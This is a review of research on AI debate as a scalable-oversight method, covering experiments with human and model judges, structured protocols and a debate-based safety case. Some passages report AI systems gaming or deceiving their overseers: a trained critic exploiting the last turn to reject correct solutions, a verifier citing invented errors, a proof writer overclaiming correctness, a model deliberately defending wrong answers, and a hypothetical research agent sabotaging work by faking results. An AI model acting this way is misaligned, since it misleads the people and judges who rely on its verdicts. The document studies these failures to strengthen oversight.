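Bowman found the result partly worrying because, after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, and he saw no easy way to lower that rate. Michael and colleagues also note that their judges began with no strong opinion about the stories, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate works on judges with political or ethical convictions. On harder questions, both sides might argue in ways too complex for the judge to follow, and the debate would end in a stalemate.

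In 2024, researchers moved from human debaters to language models. Akbir Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judges and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues let judges see the whole problem in tasks such as mathematics, code and logic, and found smaller and less consistent gains. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found that training a model to win debates against itself also improved judges' accuracy.

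Debate's gains when the text is hidden from judges are hard to interpret because part of the debaters' advantage is access to the text. Suppose the question is why a character left home, and the story says on page 12 that she had a letter from her brother. A debater who quotes that sentence has nearly answered the question for the judge. Given enough turns, the debaters could quote the entire story, and the judge could then read it and ignore their arguments. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in these experiments shrinks when judges can see the passage.

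Access to information matters in practice too, since an AI system may have read far more than its supervisor. But a supervisor can also have all the relevant material and lack the expertise to use it. Bowman's group wrote GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test debate across this kind of gap. Scientists from other fields did poorly even with 30 to 45 minutes and a search engine, but in 2023 the models weren't good enough to debate the questions.

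### A second opinion on a visible answer

By 2026 models were strong enough to test debate without hiding information from the judge. The limits of free-form debate had also become a research topic, which Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) address directly in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Elasky and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a weaker model can tell if a stronger model's answer is correct, and whether hearing from a critic helps.

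Their tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program checked every answer against the benchmark's tests or solution. A companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added more than 700 mathematics problems from three other sets.

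The debater was always better at the task than the judge. On the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The gap was smaller on code, where Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%.

The proposer gave a solution, the critic made an opening statement for or against it, and both sides then wrote two rounds of simultaneous rebuttals. The judge then said whether the solution was correct. To find out which part of this process helped, the researchers also tested three other conditions, in which the judge saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence of it (open consultancy), or the solution with only the critic's opening statement.

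They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1. The F1 score for wrong answers is high when the judge catches most of them and rarely rejects a correct one. Macro-F1 averages this score with the matching score for correct answers. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that approves every answer is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100, because it never catches a mistake.

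| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | With defence | With critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
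| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the first three rows, the critic's opening raised the score by 14 to 18.5 points over the solution alone. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. The critic could point to an input on which a program fails, or to an example that a proposed rule doesn't fit. On these pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often.

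Comparing debate only with consultancy overstates its benefit on mathematics. Elasky and colleagues count gpt-oss as a success there because full debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but the judge did just as well with the solution alone. The proposer's defence had made the judge worse, and the critic only reversed that effect. For the stronger Qwen pairing, debate gained 15.5 points over consultancy but 4.9 over the solution alone.

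Someone deciding whether to add debate to a grading system could also leave out the proposer's defence, so they would care more about whether debate improves on judging the solution alone than whether it improves on consultancy.

A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, since it penalises a judge who says "correct" too often even if both judges are guessing. Elasky and colleagues responded with accuracy figures. Debate still beat consultancy by about 11 percentage points on the puzzles and by 7.6 for the stronger Qwen pairing on code. On mathematics, however, that pairing's gain was 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 in accuracy. Much of the difference between debate and consultancy there was in how readily the judge approved solutions, most of which were correct.

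The gain on code also depended on the judge's prompt. Elasky and colleagues found that a simpler prompt reduced debate's advantage for the stronger Qwen pairing from 14 points to 7.3, mainly because consultancy improved.

The gains might also come from debate using more computation. Elasky and colleagues tested this on code by giving the judge two independent consultants, and report that adding the second didn't close the gap with debate. The second consultant argued for its own answer but didn't check the first. They haven't yet run this comparison on the puzzles.

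### Who is doing the checking?

Debate helped only some pairings of critic and judge. Elasky and colleagues explain that it helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. On code, the gpt-oss critic was no better than its judge, so the first condition was not met. This judge also did less of its own checking when a critic was present. Among transcripts where it reached the right verdict, it had verified the solution itself in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one.

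This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. In every pairing in the original paper, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The successful pairings also included the most capable models.

The critic's ability seems to explain most of the result. In the successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic. In the code and mathematics pairings, which are examined separately in the companion post, critics sometimes erred. For the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics tend to err on harder problems. Elasky and colleagues still conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, even though they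 had told it to verify the solution itself.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's high rates of checking, where the same judge verified the solution in 98% of correct verdicts after a full debate on code. But the paper reports that rate only for correct verdicts, so it can't show whether a judge would catch a misleading critic.

If the judge mostly copies the critic, a designer could get nearly the same labels by asking the critic alone. That would be fine if the critic were honest, but debate is supposed to work even when nobody knows which model to trust. A judge that adds nothing to the critic's verdict gives no protection against a dishonest critic.

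The reader who questioned macro-F1 made a related objection that the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Both sides may agree, and neither has to defend a false answer. This is closer to the peer review that Bowman had turned down than to the criminal trial in his analogy. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate isn't adversarial and said they want to train models in both versions.

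Another reader pointed out that every critic came from the same model family as its judge. This may make each model unusually good at interpreting the other's output, but it may also lead both to miss the same mistakes. The researchers thought shared errors were the more likely problem and planned to test pairs from different families.

### What rebuttals add

With visible code and puzzles, nearly all of the benefit of debate came before the rebuttals began, even though debate is supposed to work through the exchange of arguments.

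For the three pairings that benefited in the original paper, judges gave the same verdict with or without the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases, and the table shows changes of about one point. The weakest pairing on mathematics scored five points lower with rebuttals than without.

Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure in which a proposer generates an answer, an independent critic checks it once, and the judge receives both the answer and the critique. This seems sensible for grading a finished program, because two more rounds of argument between the proposer and critic don't make a failing test input more convincing.

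But these debaters had no reason to lie convincingly, so rebuttals had little to expose. Rebuttals might matter more against a critic that invents a plausible fault, because the proposer could then show that the program handles the input correctly. They might also improve training by giving models more varied arguments to learn from. The experiment measured only verdicts, and Elasky and colleagues make no claim about training.

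### Judges who already have an opinion

Bowman worried that human judges might have blind spots that training cannot remove. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, and they reanalyse earlier work in which a simple oversight protocol seemed to help. A judge who already believes the wrong answer is a harder test than one who has never heard of the story.

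Carro and colleagues tested this by having 507 people recruited online judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject, for example that such aircraft never existed. Each judge chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read a debate about the same statements and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

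Judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the improvement with debate was statistically significant.

The contrast with consultancy is weaker than these changes suggest, because the debate group started almost ten points lower. Even if the debate had only confused its judges into guessing at random, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to 50%. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, which is few enough that the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

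Carro and colleagues also checked whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. For example, some judges read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answered a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, almost the same as on questions about the debated statements, but the researchers couldn't rule out that judges were guessing on the related ones.

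The confidence scores offer a rough test of Bowman's rule that judges should withhold a verdict until they are fully satisfied. Carro and colleagues combined these judges with another group that had read debates before a group discussion. Across both groups, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. Among the 27.6% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy was 75%. However, Bowman's judges would have had months of practice and feedback, while these people each read a single debate.

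Combining several judges helped somewhat. When people's answers were decided by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve the results further.

The same debates gave mixed results with language models as judges. These figures are for models without any instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant |
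|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models answered correctly before the debate, probably because of their training data, so debate could lower their accuracy much more than raise it. Even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than the people. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, doesn't reflect this difference between the models and the people, or the improvement of GPT-5.2. The drop in accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, is more worrying. It had answered most of the questions correctly, but after reading a debate in which one side was right, it did no better than chance.

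To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed some judge models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds for good reasons. A judge that keeps its false belief may be following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

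Increasing a panel of these instructed models from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven didn't reliably improve accuracy, because copies with the same false belief tend to make the same mistake. When the copies discussed their verdicts, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer. In panels of three, a minority judge who was right abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while one who was wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges who were wrong switched more often than those who were right, though the difference was clear only in panels of seven.

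Other work has found better results with models that take on a point of view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that models with assigned personas judged more accurately than human judges or models without personas, and they consider debate promising for contested subjects. Carro and colleagues suggest that the methods may differ in how far an assigned belief overrides what a model already knows.

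The researchers think results with AI judges were mixed because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. This fits the experiments with hidden stories and the people in their study, who were unfamiliar with the subjects and may have learned new facts from the debaters. But the researchers didn't vary how much judges knew, and they wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them.

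### Why these figures don't carry over to stronger debaters

The debaters in the 2026 experiments followed prompts and were not trained to win. A judge's accuracy against such debaters can be a poor guide to accuracy against trained ones. Suppose a judge rejects 90 out of 100 false answers. If training rewards a debater for the ten that get through, the debater will learn to produce more answers like those ten. The same judge could then be wrong most of the time. Carro and colleagues make the same point about their fixed statements, which test an average case rather than the worst false claims a debater could find.

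Bowman described encouraging early experiments at Anthropic with debaters based on Claude 2, each of which wrote one long argument. Optimising them to win raised their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by 100 points, so an optimised debater should beat an unoptimised one about 64% of the time. The judge's accuracy also rose. But the judge was itself a version of Claude 2 with additional training on the correct answers, so the experiments didn't test whether a judge much weaker than the debaters could judge accurately.

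*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied debates between models of varying strength on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The debaters' success stayed about the same as they became more capable, while judges improved with their own general ability. The paper presents this as promising, since a good judge may be able to cope with extremely persuasive debaters. But one would also expect debaters' success to stay flat when both improve together, because each faces a stronger opponent. The experiment also assumes that both debaters try to win. Two copies of one model might instead avoid exposing each other, and accuracy figures from debates where both sides try to win don't show whether they would.

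Comparing figures across experiments is of little use because the judges, tasks and baselines differ. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the existing debate experiments don't generalise to other oversight methods and proposes a common benchmark.

Researchers can also measure accuracy only on questions where they know the answer. Bowman proposed training judges on such questions and then using them on harder ones, but he called it an open question whether their skill would transfer. Elasky and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to tasks such as designing experiments, where no program can check the answer.

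Stronger proposers may also make mistakes that are harder to find. In the experiments with code and puzzles, critics erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, and a judge who follows the critic then approves them too. Earlier work that Elasky and colleagues cite found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. Whether debate keeps working depends on which of these abilities grows faster, and testing one debater with one judge can't show which one does.

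## Partly structured formats, and formal protocols tried on language models

A designer who doesn't need a theorem can add a rule or two to free-form debate, each aimed at a known way of cheating. Researchers have tried rules for turn order, fact-checking and fixed sides, mostly in 2026 and on a small scale. They have run even fewer trials of the formal protocols with language models.

### The last word

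In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, researchers at MATS, a training programme in AI safety, found that a critic learned to exploit the final turn. A proposer solves a competition mathematics problem, the critic assesses the solution, the proposer replies, and the critic makes a final statement. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct.

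During training, the critic learned to say first that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. The verdicts of a judge as capable as the debaters changed in the same way, but more slowly.

The proposer's solutions kept improving anyway. With the weaker judge, they were more accurate than after training with a proposer alone, though less accurate than when the reward came directly from the known answers. This comparison rests on one training run per format, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts. A developer might tolerate bad verdicts, but only if they want better solutions and don't need the verdicts themselves.

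*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) proposes a remedy from American policy debate, a school and college competition between teams of two. The affirmative team defends a proposition and the negative team opposes it.

1. The teams alternate four long constructive speeches, in which they set out their arguments. After each speech, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes.
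2. The teams then give four shorter rebuttals and may not introduce new arguments.
3. The negative team gives the first rebuttal and the affirmative team gives the last, which reverses the earlier order.

A critic who saved an objection for the end would waste it, because judges know to ignore new arguments in a rebuttal. The reversed speaking order gives the negative team two speeches in a row. In the high-school version, the affirmative team then has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of speeches. Many debaters cope with the time limits by talking at about 300 words a minute, and a model with a word limit might similarly learn a compressed style that people can't follow.

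The proposal includes no experiment. It relies on the judge to notice and disregard new arguments, but the weaker judge in the MATS runs was swayed even by strong language. Giving the proposer the last word could also lead judges to accept more wrong solutions. When verdicts serve as training rewards, Elasky and colleagues care most about that error, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

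David Africa, a former tournament champion who has run AI debate experiments, replied that people can learn more from human formats about how debate fails than about its promise. Human debaters pick up phrases like "structural reasons" because judges reward them, and he has seen something similar with models. He also warned that extra roles and rules make the game harder to analyse and may weaken self-play, in which a model always has an equally strong opponent because it trains against itself. The MATS format already has some of this problem, since proposing and criticising are different tasks.

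Ethan Elasky, another former debater, pointed out that policy debaters must present their whole case in the opening speeches, a requirement that would limit AI debate to problems in the complexity class MA. For free-text debate, he suggested that each side state its full case at the start and that any later argument respond to something new. Debaters could also write simultaneously, but without that rule both might still save their best point for the end.

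A small test suggests that extra turns matter more when a debater is trying to exploit the judge. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, the proposer writes up to 20 solutions and submits the most successful one, which imitates training but takes little compute. When only a judge assessed the solutions, this selection raised the proposer's win rate and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed the effect, and a rebuttal round raised accuracy further. Rebuttals had changed little in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where nobody optimised against the judge. But the best-of-n test used only ten coding questions, and its small accuracy gains from optimisation weren't statistically significant.

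### Penalties for invented errors

The MATS researchers suggest penalising a critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already built a related safeguard into its training for mathematical proofs, which Li and colleagues describe as "debate-like". One model writes a proof, a verifier criticises it, and a further check assesses the criticism.

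In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to list a proof's errors and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close this score came to a human expert's. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing invented errors.

To prevent this, experts also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the team used their grades to train a meta-verifier. It checks whether the alleged errors exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

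R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where the factors measure whether the response has the required form, how closely its score matches the expert's, and how good its criticism is. If an expert gives a proof 0.5 and the verifier does the same on the basis of an imaginary error, R_score is 1 but R_meta can be 0, and the verifier earns nothing.

The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this improvement, so some of it may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

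The team then trained the proof writer to assess its own work. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up 24%. A writer that produces a worthless proof but explains exactly what is wrong with it receives a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect receives nothing. Before this training, the writer tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

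As the proofs got harder to grade, the team replaced human labels with repeated checks. The verifier examined each proof many times, and an alleged error counted only if most meta-verifications confirmed it. The last two training rounds needed no human labels. With a large search over candidate proofs, the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

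This is good evidence that developers can use layers of criticism in large-scale training, though the competition scores don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed. The method also avoids the hardest part of debate. It rewards its verifier for agreeing with a grade, whereas the MATS critic was rewarded for winning. The first grades also came from experts who could already judge the proofs.

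### A judge with a few fact-checks

Another natural improvement is to let the judge check some of the debaters' claims. In a small 2026 experiment, this made the verdicts worse.

The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, then generated 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B saw the description. One argued for the right answer and the other for a plausible wrong one, and each made three statements. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask a separate model whether the description supported a particular claim. That model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

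The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which covers 39.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

With two checks, the larger judge made about 30 mistakes instead of six. The smaller judge made more mistakes with one check, which could easily be chance, but checks clearly didn't bring the expected improvement.

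The experimenter read the debates that judges had decided correctly without checks and incorrectly with them. For the larger judge, about 60% of these errors began when the checking model gave a misleading answer about a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute. The checking model answered "no" instead of "not addressed", which made the honest debater look like a liar.

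The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. When the answer was "yes", the judge trusted the rest of that debater's case. This accounted for about 80% of its new errors.

Better instructions for the checking model might fix the first problem. The second arises because the judge has to guess which claim matters, which is the weakness of free text that recursion is meant to fix. Stronger judges may also choose better. In the model pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that debate failed, judges tended to summarise the arguments instead of verifying them, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did verify.

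### Accepting a claim only after enough checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a protocol in which one AI model makes a claim and supplies details, and a person does the checking. Acceptance depends only on checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. The person can also ask for explanations, but a persuasive explanation doesn't count as evidence.

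In their example, an AI model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, including that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. Each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records.

1. The evidence score starts at 1.
2. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, where q̄ is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes.
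3. A failed check leads to immediate rejection.
4. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chosen risk of accepting a false claim. If the rounds run out first, the organiser rejects it.

The limit q̄ allows for human error:

q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q).

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly.

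The theorem guarantees that a false claim is accepted with probability at most δ, whatever the AI model outputs. If the claim is false, the score can't rise on average from one round to the next. Because the score also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The organiser can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of accepting a false claim.

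A true claim has a weaker guarantee. If the AI model supplies the right details with probability at least a in each round, the chance of acceptance over K rounds is at least (a × c)ᴷ, provided K passes are enough to reach the threshold. More checks lower the risk of accepting a false claim but give a true one more chances to be rejected because of someone's mistake.

This becomes a serious problem when a single error could be anywhere in a long list. With 100 requirements, a random check might find the only conflict 1% of the time. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, q̄ is 0.991, acceptance at δ = 5% takes 332 passes, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives them all is practically zero. To raise that guarantee to 90%, the organiser could make only about one mistake in 2,800 checks, even with a perfectly reliable AI model. Going through the list twice would take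 200 checks and would miss a single conflict only about 1% of the time if the organiser's mistakes were independent.

The protocol works much better when each check covers more of the claim. To check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply them again or use a shorter random test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2%. Five short tests, with the same total effort, lower that limit to 3.3%. The reliability figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them with people.

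The paper also reports simulations in which a second language model questions the first, but these use ordinary dialogue without the scoring rule. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of them. This rose to 9.1% when Sonnet knew that its questioner was a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. On a harder set of questions, without deliberate deception, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and 25.0% of its correct ones, so acceptance by the weaker model was no sign that an answer was correct.

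### Debaters who may change their minds

Fixed sides force one debater to keep defending a wrong answer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, drop the fixed sides and ask both models to find the truth together. They borrow from mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute without deciding who is right.

The models begin with different answers. In each turn, they look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. They update their confidence and then either keep their answer or adopt the other one. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

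The experiment used 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions. In every case, exactly one of the two models initially gave the correct answer. The table shows the judges' average accuracy and, for comparison, the accuracy of the better model's initial answers.

| Model pair | Independent advice from both | Fixed-side debate | Disagreement resolution | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
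| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Overall | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, but debate was a weak baseline. It did worse than showing the judge independent advice from the two models in 8 of the 12 combinations. Choosing between the two answers at random would have been right half the time, and always trusting the better model would have beaten both methods overall.

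The judges contributed very little to the cooperative method. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the comparison Jiang and colleagues report, the judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. The result therefore depends on which model changes its answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves, including 36% in which it abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude were about 38% accurate as a pair, because they usually agreed on the wrong answer.

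Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. They assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. That seems too favourable to disagreement resolution. Debate at least requires the honest model to keep objecting, whereas in disagreement resolution a dishonest model that never concedes could win over an accommodating partner, and the judge would then see two experts agreeing.

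The advantage also depended on the judge's strength. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points for stronger ones. Judges who can follow the arguments seem to learn something from continued disagreement.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou went further than these partial formats and trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in what they describe as the first complete trial of the protocol. They used the QuALITY reading-comprehension questions from earlier free-form experiments and began with two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

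Alice, the prover, claimed that an answer was correct, and Bob, the estimator, gave probabilities for her subclaims. After the last round, larger models from OpenAI and Google decided by majority vote in place of the human judge.

Bob trained after every batch of debates, and Alice after every fifth. Bob's training minimised the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Alice was rewarded for exposing Bob's errors and for breaking down the claim in ways that led to correct answers.

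Neither model learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and his Brier score fluctuated throughout. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar problems, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though he could see the whole passage. In the untrained comparison, some apparently perfect Brier scores came from debates in which Bob gave no valid probability.

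Guan and Hou write in the abstract that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses". The results don't support this, because Alice barely changed during training and so can't have learned to exploit Bob. They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, yet they list small models and limited computing power among its likely causes. Without a successful run for comparison, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

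The training also departed from the theory. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, Bob's loss equals Alice's gain, but here Bob learned directly from the judge models' labels. The debates were too shallow for obfuscated arguments to matter, and Guan and Hou included no deliberately hidden flaws. Their results show that small models have difficulty playing the game at all, but not whether the protocol protects an honest player from obfuscation.

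Guan and Hou suggest checking that the judge models give consistent answers, then training Bob separately until his probabilities are reliable. They would also replace free-form subclaims with fixed types, such as a quotation from the passage or a statement that one claim follows from another. That would make the format more rigid than the theory requires, in the hope that models could learn it.

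Their paper describes, for comparison, a recursive debate without probability estimates, but reports no results for it. Nobody seems to have published a trial of OpenAI's cross-examination rule on language models. This is surprising, because models are easy to copy, unlike OpenAI's human debaters.

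## From a proof about the game to a trained model

A theorem about a debate format describes which strategy earns the most under the rules, but a developer needs to know how a particular model behaves. Training may never have led the model to that strategy. Even if it did, the judge may have rewarded wrong answers, or the model may change once people rely on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by researchers at UK AISI in May 2025, sets out what a developer would have to establish to close this gap. It outlines a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting).

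### Four claims about a research agent

The sketch concerns an AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by faking results. One copy advises staff but can't run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre.

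To argue that this second copy is safe, the company would have to defend four claims. The percentages here are invented.

1. Training has brought the model close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could score much better by behaving differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small share of cases, say 1%.
3. While the model is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, say 2%.
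4. A model with that error rate can't do unacceptable harm in this setting.

The researchers also name conditions these claims depend on. A format can help most with obfuscated arguments, since its rules determine whether such an argument can win. It can help somewhat with human input by giving judges easier questions. But it can't provide an exploration guarantee, the researchers' term for assurance that the debaters have tried the strategies that would earn high rewards. It also can't replace online training, in which the company keeps training the model while using it.

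Nobody can check all the model's answers against the truth, so the researchers compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which every argument and counterargument is written out and a judge evaluates every endpoint. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, but not that the procedure's answers are right.

One reason for doubt is that people can't argue step by step for everything they know. An experienced researcher may sense that a project is unpromising without being able to derive it. A term may also change its meaning from one subclaim to another, as "the iceberg" did in OpenAI's physics debates. A judge who looks at each endpoint separately won't notice the change, even after looking at all of them. Cross-examination guards against this, but the researchers say that prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, does not. They hope someone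 will combine the two.

They did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument of this kind. Theorists have since corrected the guarantee for prover-estimator debate and found a simpler protocol for the same problems, but both results are about the game, not what training produces.

### A fixed target or a moving one

Both debaters change during training, so each faces a changing opponent. If honest play is a dominant strategy, it remains the best choice however the opponent changes, which is why Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable. In their October 2026 protocol, Bob can follow the same calculation whatever Alice does.

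A developer could therefore write Bob as a short program and train only Alice. Her opponent would never change, so her training would be an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. It could still be slow. With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three rounds, Alice might lose only one in 64 of the debates in which she lies, so training would have to detect a difference of about 1.6 percentage points in her win rate.

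In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Suppose a company has ten branches, and Alice always hides an error in the third branch's accounts. Bob learns to doubt that figure and trust the others. If Alice moves the error to the seventh branch, his estimates for both branches are wrong, and she has the advantage until he adjusts. She can then move it again, and the two could go on like this without Alice ever becoming more honest.

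Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee requires Bob to respond to Alice, because their proof constructs a good Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which works only once her strategy is fixed. Training Bob more often than Alice imitates this order, but the theorem doesn't establish how much extra training is enough.

The UK AISI researchers offer one piece of evidence, which they call weak, that training could find the equilibrium. Algorithms can quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table of both players' strategies. But a debater who can write even 100 words has far too many strategies to list. The researchers also suspect that debate may be slow to learn, because turning what a model knows from experience into step-by-step arguments could require very large argument trees.

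### Moves that training never rewards

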